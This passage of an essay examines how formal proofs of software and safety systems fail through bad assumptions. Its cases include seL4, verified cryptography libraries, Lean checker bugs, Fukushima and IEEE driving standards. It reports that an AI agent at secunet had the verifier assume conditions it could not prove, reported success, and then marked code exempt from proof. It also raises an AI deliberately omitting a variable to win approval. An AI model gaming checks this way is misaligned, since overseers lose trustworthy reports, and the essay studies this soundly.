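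The attacks did not refute the confidentiality proof, which had explicitly excluded timing channels when it was published in 2013. But a customer who had read only that the kernel was proved to keep secrets could have wrongly concluded that it was safe from these attacks. As with the Wi-Fi handshake, the model lacked a variable that mattered, but this time seL4's developers knew about the omission and wrote it down, so their users could look for other protection.

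The channel remained open after it was documented. Researchers who measured x86 and Arm processors found that some had no instruction to clear parts of their internal state and no way to disable the features involved. No kernel could have closed those channels in software, so a full repair depends on processor manufacturers. The seL4 researchers have since worked out formally what a processor would have to provide, and are adding those requirements to the kernel's proofs.

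seL4 also has one of the best-known successes. DARPA's program High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which Ammann cites as a precedent, used the kernel and other verified components in vehicles that included a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter. DARPA hired expert attackers to test the results. In one test, the attackers began with control of a less important part of the helicopter's computer system. They could disable that part, but could not break out of it to interfere with the flight.

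The attackers could try any way in, including ones that violated the proof's assumptions, so this is better evidence than a test written by the developers. But it covers only the attacks that one team tried in a limited time. A test of whether attackers can take over the flight computer also provides little evidence about whether a secret leaks slowly through a timing channel.

### Verified cryptographic libraries

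Cryptographic code suits verification well because it is short and has an exact standard to meet. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written by a developer of two verified libraries, describes their record. The older one, HACL\*, has been in use for nine years, including in Firefox and Linux. Its developers write and verify the code in a language called F\*, convert it into about 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and add about 1,800 lines of unverified C.

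Twice in those nine years, the developers found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 unverified lines, which are little more than 1% of the total. Users typically found these bugs by running the library on a kind of computer the developers had not tested.

The newer library, libcrux, became the subject of a dispute in 2026. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 defects in libcrux and a related library from the same company, Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code. One of the nine gave wrong results on some processors and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Bhargavan accepts the blame for that bug, which was in code that did not run on the test machines.

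The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, published details of three of them shortly after Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Two of those three were errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers to save space and later restores them approximately. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), someone had copied a rounding constant from the formula for compression into the formula for decompression. A compressed 0 should decompress to 0, but under the specification it could become 832.

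The program used the right formula, so users got correct results. But the program and the specification disagreed, so a complete proof that they matched should have been impossible. The mistake went undetected because the build system accepted the relevant proof without checking it.

The third error was a lemma (a step in a proof) stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit. The build system skipped this proof too, because it was slow to check. Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever turned on the full check, while Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan writes that every change has to pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. The two accounts conflict and both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check the public build settings that Symbolic Software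 quotes.

Cryspen has fixed several of the defects. Its security advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) credits Kobeissi with reporting some of the defects it lists. Symbolic Software (2026) also found two places where the running code for digital signatures broke the official standard, and Cryspen fixed the first in early March.

Errors can also enter when a program is translated into the model. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust programs into F\*, and the proof is about the translation. Symbolic Software (2026) wrote Rust programs that hax translates, without warning, into F\* code that behaves differently. The differences undermine the security of the cryptography, yet the programs pass all the usual tests. These programs were deliberately constructed examples, not bugs in a released library.

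Kobeissi compared libcrux with a library that Amazon has partly verified and found the same types of failure in both. The companies behind them differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs routinely.

### Software that AI wrote and proved

AI agents can now write a program and its proof together, which makes verified software much cheaper and creates new ways for an assumption to be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote at the German company secunet. An automatic verifier proved all 49,280 mathematical conditions it generated from the code. For three of the projects, a person spent about 16 hours supervising, and the AI cost €150. Philipp estimates, from a single comparison with a human developer, that the work took 20 to 40 times less human effort than usual.

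The verifier proved that some of the basic routines compute the right function, but for all the network protocols it proved only that the code is free of certain runtime errors, such as reading outside its allotted memory. Most of the defects that survived made the code behave incorrectly without causing any of those errors.

In an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent put two values in the wrong order when calculating the encryption keys. No proof covered the order because the specification omitted it. The opening exchange with a standard SSH program succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed. Testing two copies of the new program against each other would probably have missed the bug, since both would have made the same mistake.

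In another case, the agent wrote a routine that always packs two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of an encryption method called FrodoKEM. The proofs succeeded, and the routine passed the official test cases for that version. The test cases for the larger versions revealed the error.

The agent also introduced false assumptions. When it could not prove some conditions, it inserted commands that made the verifier assume them, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Some exemptions are legitimate, such as those for code that communicates with the operating system, so an automatic ban would not work and people still have to review them.

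An AI-written version of zlib, a widely used compression library, was also tested hard. It is written in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. According to Lean (2026), an AI converted the library and proved that decompressing any compressed data gives back the original. That theorem is useful but narrower than it sounds. It would also hold for a program that compressed nothing and left the data unchanged, and it covers only files made by the library's own compressor, although an attacker can send any file.

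kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in April 2026. The blogger, Kiran Gopinathan, removed the proofs and documentation so that an AI agent would not know the code was verified, and told the agent to look for bugs. The agent ran the program on about 106 million inputs in 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover:

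- The part that reads the headers of archive files believed whatever size the file claimed. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain an enormous amount of data could crash the program. Nobody had verified this part.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code behind every Lean program, could reserve far too little memory for a very large request and then write past the end of it. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime is correct.

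The second bug affected this library and every other Lean program that handles data of that type. A developer had submitted a fix by the time Gopinathan updated the article.

Verification can also expose errors before anyone relies on the code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that an AI agent got stuck trying to verify a routine from SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The routine sometimes overwrote output it had just produced. The agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers independently found the same bug by comparing the program's output with another version's.

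*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a verification campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, and attributes this to the tests that Rust's developers already run. The campaign did find some missing or incorrect safety notes, and some low-level operations that gave wrong results. When code is already thoroughly tested, a proof may add confidence without revealing many new bugs.

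### Errors in the proof checker

All these proofs rely on a checker, which is itself a program. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent machine-checked disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, to demonstrate a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof. The flaw let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement. Even "0 = 1" passed, and Lean's list of the assumptions behind the proof was empty (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

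A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof. Lean (2026) explains that nanoda had a different flaw, which Kumar exploited in the same proof. Two independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, because a mistaken proof is unlikely to trigger both flaws, but they protect less well against someone who studies each of them. Such an attacker can make both checkers fail together, as fog can with the two obstacle detectors, so the assumption that their failures are independent no longer holds.

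Gopinathan identified the kernel flaw on July 28, and Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day. De Moura expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Lean's release notes list other kernel soundness bugs. For some of them, a user's only safeguard would have been to add a checker such as nanoda.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a milder problem. One of Lean's text-handling functions gave a different answer when compiled than its logical definition did, and the company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof relied on an option that trusts the compiler, not on a fault in the kernel. Lean listed this as an extra assumption, so a careful reader could have seen it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch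 within five days.

None of the earlier failures in compilers, servers or cryptographic libraries came from a flaw of this kind in a checker's core. The fault in IronFleet's tools was in a script around the checker, and libcrux's build system never ran the checker. Flaws in the core may matter more as people accept proofs from AI systems they do not trust.

### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

Physical assumptions can fail in the same way, although few physical systems have machine-checked proofs. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a conventional safety case, which assumed a maximum tsunami height. The original design in the 1960s allowed for a wave of about 3.1 m, based on one that reached a nearby port in 1960. The plant's operator, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 m in 2002 and 6.1 m in 2009.

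On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 to 15 m high reached the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the buildings of the four worst-affected reactors stood 10 m above sea level. Water flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, the cooling systems lost power, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

The failed assumption was a parameter range. The engineers considered the right variable, water height, and knew that a tsunami could flood the plant, but they set the limit too low. Runtime monitoring could not have compensated, because a warning that the wave would exceed 6.1 m would have come less than an hour before it arrived, too late to raise the seawall.

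TEPCO's engineers had already calculated in 2008 that an earthquake of a type government seismologists considered possible could send a wave of up to 15.7 m to the site. The company doubted the assumption about the earthquake and asked for further study instead of building new defenses. Japan's 2013 rules require each plant to prepare for a tsunami larger than any on record at its site and to protect essential equipment from flooding.

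As with the Warsaw runway accident, people discovered the false assumption behind the disaster only because it caused harm. Most of the software bugs were found in tests, before anyone suffered serious damage.

### How far the cases support a general conclusion

A failure rate cannot be estimated from these cases, because people publish articles about verified systems that fail, and about a few that withstand attack, but nobody keeps a list of those that run for years without trouble. The searches for bugs were also uneven. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in operating systems and hardware.

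In the software cases, the errors were mostly in unverified code next to the verified part, in specifications that left something out, and in the tools that run or translate the proofs. Investigators rarely found that a program had violated a property that was correctly stated and proved.

That is partly because of how bugs are classified. If a proved program breaks its specification, then the checker, the compiler or something else the proof assumed must have been wrong, and investigators record the bug there. Verdi's memory failure happened in code that came from verified source, but the study counts it as a shim bug. A better test of whether proofs prevent errors is whether verified parts have fewer bugs of a given type than similar parts without proofs.

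Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 reported bugs from four widely used distributed systems without proofs, and 12 of them, about 2%, were in protocols. If protocol bugs were equally common in the three verified systems, a sample of 11 bugs, the number found in their shims, would have about a 79% chance of containing none, so finding none would be weak evidence that the proofs had prevented them. But most of the 555 bugs were in storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes largely lack. Among the 58 bugs in protocols, communication, recovery and logging, about 21% were in protocols, and at that rate the chance of finding none falls to about 8%.

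Those percentages are rough, because the systems differ greatly and bugs are not independent of one another. They suggest that the proofs helped, but they are not conclusive. The evidence from CompCert is clearer, because the same testing tool repeatedly found errors in the middle stages of other compilers but none in CompCert's.

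## Where the judgment is made, and by whom

Suppose engineers have a verifier they trust completely, and it has proved that a self-driving car always keeps a safe distance. Somebody still had to choose the model, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on the proof. Six decisions remain:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variables to include | The developer's engineers, sometimes starting from a standard | Accident records, experience, lists of hazards | The variables in the model, but not easily what is missing |
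| Which dynamics to allow | The same engineers, guided by physics and traffic law | Vehicle tests, observed driving | The equations and rules, if the developer publishes them |
| Where to set the ranges | The developer, or occasionally a regulator | Track tests, traffic recordings | The numbers, by repeating the measurements |
| How measurements map to the model | The developer and its sensor suppliers | Sensor tests with known objects and distances | Little, without access to the car's sensor data |
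| How much doubt to accept | The developer, and in some industries a regulator or independent assessor | Expert estimates, the harm a failure would do | The reasoning, if somebody wrote it down |
| When to withdraw the guarantee | Usually the company that operates the system | Alarms from monitors, accidents, new research | Whether the company followed a rule it had announced beforehand |

### What the IEEE standards settle

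The car industry has tried to make some of these decisions jointly. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published the *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (IEEE 2846-2022), which sets out a minimum list of assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider when they build safety models.

The assumptions cover behavior that is "reasonably foreseeable". In slides about the nearly final draft, IEEE (2022) defines this as behavior that is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The slides describe seven common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction where parked cars hide the traffic. For each type of road user in each situation, the working group asked which features of its motion could affect safety and wrote an assumption about each one.

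For a car following another vehicle, the list contains one assumption, that the vehicle in front never brakes harder than some maximum. This maximum is B in the formula for the safe following distance. If a third vehicle is following behind, the list also includes the assumptions that this vehicle accelerates no harder than some maximum, brakes at least as hard as some minimum, and responds within a set time. The draft gives no values for these limits.

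The standard therefore helps developers choose variables but leaves them to set the ranges. Its list of variables is also incomplete, and according to the slides, the situations are not exhaustive. A developer could consider every assumption on the list and still leave out loose cargo, because it is not a road user.

An amendment, *IEEE 2846a-2025*, adds situations and types of road user. The approved draft went on sale in May 2026, with a formal edition due in the summer (IEEE, 2026). A longer list makes it less likely that a developer overlooks something, but all the assumptions in the draft of the original standard concern how people and vehicles move. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model also has to cover the social world, because many of the unforeseen consequences of an AI system's actions depend on how people behave. For example, a list of speeds and braking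 rates does not cover drivers who learn that automated cars always give way and start cutting in front of them.

### Who sets the numbers

Regulators had set very few of these limits when the working group presented its draft, and the slides mention only two rules. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking by the automated car at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver. Germany allows developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, where B was 8 m/s², using the German figure would lengthen the safe gap from 58 m to about 70 m.

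Where no regulator has set a value, developers have to find one in data. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) describes this task for the IEEE assumptions, treating each one as a limit whose value has to come from recorded traffic. The recordings do not settle these values, because the results differ between sources. The working group reviewed 30 technical documents and found top pedestrian speeds in laboratory tests of 1.8 m/s for walking and 4 m/s for jogging. For people crossing illegally at junctions, one source gave a maximum of 4.6 m/s and another gave 12.4 m/s, which is about the top speed of the world's best sprinters.

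Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 3 m to the side of the car's path. The pedestrian reaches the path in 1.7 s at 1.8 m/s, about 0.65 s at 4.6 m/s, and about 0.24 s at 12.4 m/s. In the last case, a car with a response time of 0.5 s could not begin to brake before the pedestrian reached its path. A developer who assumed the highest speed would have to make the car drive very slowly past every parked van, but assuming the walking speed would ignore people who run.

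*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes a way to choose the range of behavior that a proof assumes. The developer picks a threshold, in events per hour of driving, then uses data to find a range that real traffic leaves only that often. If the threshold is one event per million hours, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will meet behavior outside the range about once every ten days. Most of those events may be harmless, but the proof does not cover them. The method replaces the vague phrase "reasonably foreseeable" with a number that outsiders can dispute, but somebody still has to choose that number.

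That choice is only partly technical. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameter values in RSS as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". An expert on brakes can estimate how often cars brake harder than 8 m/s², but has no special authority on how much delay the public should accept in exchange for fewer crashes.

The choice of dynamics also involves values. As Hasuo explains, the safety proofs in RSS assume that other vehicles act responsibly, so the modeler has to decide what counts as responsible driving. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) gives the example of one car merging in front of another. By changing the limits on how each car may steer and accelerate, the modeler can give the merging car more of the responsibility for leaving enough room, which substantially changes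 which positions and speeds count as unsafe. People may disagree about these limits because they disagree about who should have to avoid a crash, even if they agree about how cars move.

### What the standards leave to developers

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321-2024, published in 2025) advises developers on applying the list. It covers how to identify the relevant situations and assumptions, find values for the assumptions, and update those values as a situation unfolds. It also covers how to validate the values by analyzing what the safety model does with them and comparing the results with the developer's performance objectives.

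This kind of validation can show that a value makes a car behave dangerously or absurdly, but it is weaker evidence about the world than a measurement. If the objectives include keeping up with traffic, a developer could reject a braking limit because it makes the car leave too large a gap, even if real cars do brake that hard.

The standards do not cover how measurements are mapped to the model. The IEEE working group states that errors in perception and prediction are outside the scope of *IEEE 2846*. Even if a developer chose excellent limits for pedestrians and cyclists, the car could apply the wrong ones if its software mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian. To check for such mistakes, an outsider would need the car's recordings and a reliable account of what was on the road.

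IEEE also says that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios", and says much the same of the recommended practice. The draft listed ways to check that a developer had considered the assumptions, including formal proofs, simulation and road tests, but set no pass/fail criteria. A developer can therefore comply with the standard and still have a model whose assumptions real traffic violates.

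In 2022, the working group said its members included vehicle makers, suppliers, universities and governments. By May 2026 it had eight voting members, all of them companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators attend occasionally as observers. The companies know a great deal about automated driving, and a serious crash would hurt any of them, but several would also benefit from limits that let their cars drive closer together. Anyone can buy the standards and criticize the list of assumptions, but the values a company uses are harder to criticize unless the company discloses them.

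### How doubt about the model limits a proved risk

A proof may put the risk of an accident at one in a million, but the person relying on it also has to consider that the model may be inadequate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two. Let X be the accident and A the event that the argument for the low risk is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

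The proof gives only P(X | A), the risk of an accident if the argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a million, the chance that the model is inadequate is 1%, and the risk of an accident in that case is also 1%. The overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. This is about a hundred times the proved figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is inadequate.

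If the verifier lowered the proved risk to one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about one in ten thousand. Reducing the chance of an inadequate model from 1% to 0.1% would lower the overall risk to about one in 90,000. Once a proved risk is very small, engineers therefore gain much more by testing the assumptions than by improving the proof.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They reply that when the stated risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. They also point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of being inadequate, the chance that both are inadequate is 1 in 10,000. But two teams of engineers with the same training may well overlook the same hazard, in which case the chances are not independent.

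The 1% figures are the weak point. To make them easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations. Suppose an engineer is 99.9% confident in the theory, 99% confident in the model if the theory is right, and 99% confident in the calculations. The chance of a flaw somewhere is then about 2.1%. A proof checker that removed all doubt about the calculations would reduce that to about 1.1%.

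Calculation errors are common enough to be worth removing. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in about 11% of statistical results. To estimate how often papers have serious flaws of any kind, they use the retraction rate, which would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They treat this as a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted. Neither estimate measures how often engineers leave a variable out of a safety model.

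### Where ε comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for a model that may go wrong at any of n steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, also depends on an estimate of ε, the probability of an error at each step. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For the guarantee to hold for the whole hour with probability 99%, ε has to be below about one in 3.6 million.

Engineers could try to support that figure by watching the system and checking the model at every step. By the earlier rule for runs of successes, they would need almost 11 million steps without an error for 95% confidence, which takes about 300 hours. The observation time grows in proportion to the period guaranteed, so a 99% guarantee for one year would need about 300 years of observation. They would also have to notice every error, including errors in variables they do not measure.

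The formula (1 − ε)^n gives a lower limit on the probability of completing n steps without an error. It assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, given that all the earlier steps went well. If engineers know only that each step's overall chance of error is at most ε, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε. With ε at one in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, the lower limit falls from 37% to zero. Neither version fits a missing variable well, because the model lacks that variable at every step.

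Aircraft engineers face the same shortage of data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, note that if a system runs n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about 50%. If engineers are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, the same n hours make it likely to run another 10n hours without failing. Regulators can then approve an aircraft for its first few months and use that experience to support approval for the next period.

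This works only if the engineers can justify their initial confidence. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the probabilities needed to manage risks are often imprecise and contested, and have to come from experts' qualitative assessments. In most cases ε comes from such assessments too. A developer who says that a world model has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong per step is usually reporting a judgment, even if the number looks like a measurement.

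### Writing the doubt down

An assurance case is a document that sets out why a system is safe, with each claim resting on more specific claims and ultimately on evidence or stated assumptions. Developers write it and assessors review it. Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a strict version called Assurance 2.0, in which every step must be logically valid. If the developer argues that a car is safe because engineers have dealt with each hazard, the case needs a separate claim that the list of hazards is complete. That claim might rest on evidence that the engineers carefully applied an accepted method for finding hazards.

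The method also requires people to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests writing a case that the system is unsafe, to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, acknowledge that checking the assumptions depends on fallible human judgment. For fallen cargo, somebody might attach a defeater to the claim that the list of hazards is complete. The developers would then have to answer it, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why the risk is small enough.

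Some doubts concern things outside the developer's control. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category for these, called contextual doubt, which includes assumptions about where and how people will use the system. It recommends monitoring as one way to manage these doubts.

An assurance case can also give each assumption a probability. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to choose these numbers and justify them, for example from past experience. Their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, assigns the task to assessors or experts on the subject and notes that some estimates may be "purely subjective".

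Deleting an assumption from a case can raise the calculated confidence in its conclusion without making the system safer. Suppose a case depends on three independent assumptions and an expert is 95% confident in each. Multiplying gives about 86% confidence in the conclusion. If the developer deletes one assumption from the document, the result rises to about 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this effect in their own earlier method. They answer that the argument is logically invalid without the missing step, so an assessor should reject it before calculating anything. That works if the assessor notices the gap, but the assessor may not notice a gap left by an assumption that nobody thought of.

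In the 2024 paper they write that the absolute values "carry little significance" and are useful mainly for comparing arguments, or parts of an argument. This is sensible, but it means that an assurance case cannot supply a trustworthy ε for Dalrymple and colleagues' formula. An outsider can still use the case to examine the assumptions, the reasons for believing them, and who accepted them.

Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want the safety specification to express society's criteria for risk, which should "ideally be determined by collective deliberation". ARIA's program includes research on how groups with different interests could agree on such criteria. A verifier can show that a risk is below one in a million relative to a model, but whether one in a million is low enough depends on what people stand to gain and lose.

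### Withdrawing a guarantee

When evidence against an assumption appears, the people running a system have to decide whether the guarantee still holds. A monitor can switch one car to its backup controller automatically, but a person has to decide whether to take the whole fleet off the road.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a safety case for an AI system that depends on people responding in time to a new kind of cyberattack. They have to detect the attack, update the safety case within five days, and take the system offline within one day if its main safety claim is no longer true. Researchers estimated their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%.

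At the time, Assurance 2.0 offered two ways to combine the estimates. The cautious one adds up the doubts, which total 115%, leaving no confidence that the whole response will work. The other multiplies the three estimates, giving about 22% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby now consider multiplication correct for this case, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. On either calculation, the guarantee would probably still be in place after the conditions that justified it had stopped holding.

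Companies also have reasons to delay. At Fukushima, TEPCO responded to its engineers' tsunami calculation by asking for more study. A rule that states in advance which evidence will suspend a guarantee would let outsiders see such a delay. It would work best if someone other than the operator could apply it.

### AI as an auditor of assumptions

Critics such as Hatfield-Dodds object that proofs only move the problem into the assumptions. In the May 2026 thesis for ARIA's program, Ammann also expects trust to concentrate in the assumptions, but treats this as a reason to build better tools for the people who check them. These tools would use AI to find hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples, and to help experts express knowledge they have never written down. Ammann hopes a small team of people could then audit the work of many more AI agents.

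How much an engineer has to trust the AI depends on what it reports. If it suggests that cargo might fall between two cars, the engineer can judge the suggestion without trusting the AI. If it reports that it found nothing missing, the engineer has to know how good it is at finding omissions.

Developers could test that by removing known variables from a model and asking the AI to find them. Suppose it finds 90%. If it did equally well on real omissions, and the developers corrected each one it found, the 1% chance of an inadequate model in the earlier example could fall to 0.1% and the overall risk to about one in 90,000. But the test would probably overstate the AI's ability, because developers can remove only variables they already know about, and the AI may have read about the same ones. Its success rate on hazards that nobody has described could be much lower.

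The 2026 software cases give some evidence in both directions. AI agents found real faults in Lean's runtime and in Microsoft's cryptographic library, but the agents at secunet left important requirements out of their specifications and sometimes had the verifier assume statements they could not prove.

In all these cases, people or agents could run the real program and compare it with what it was supposed to do. An agent auditing a model of traffic or disease can search the model quickly, but it cannot test the real world the same way. Its counterexamples show what the model allows, so they will not reveal a variable the model leaves out. To propose a missing variable, the agent has to draw on what people have written or measured elsewhere.

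AI could help considerably with that reading. The IEEE working group's review covered 30 documents and found gaps in the data for some regions and types of road user. An AI system could search thousands of accident reports and studies in many languages, and an engineer could check each source it cited. But it could not fill a gap where nobody has made the measurements. A better search would not have been enough at Fukushima either, because the engineers already had the calculation that contradicted their assumption.

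Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could also write the world models, as programs that describe how a system behaves, including its probabilities, and that people could then inspect these programs. They expect the main difficulty to be making the models predict accurately. For models learned from data, they suggest favoring theories that a computer can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. This would make a model easier to read, but a readable model can still leave out something important.

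If an AI system writes a model and a copy of the same system audits it, both may overlook the same thing. Using a different system, or human experts who have not seen the first model, would make a shared mistake less likely. A system trying to get its own plans approved would be a more serious problem, because it could deliberately omit a variable and give a plausible reason. Ammann's thesis assumes that AI can speed up this work without anyone having to trust it blindly, but acknowledges that the size of the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. The program is therefore monitoring whether the most advanced models are likely to remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
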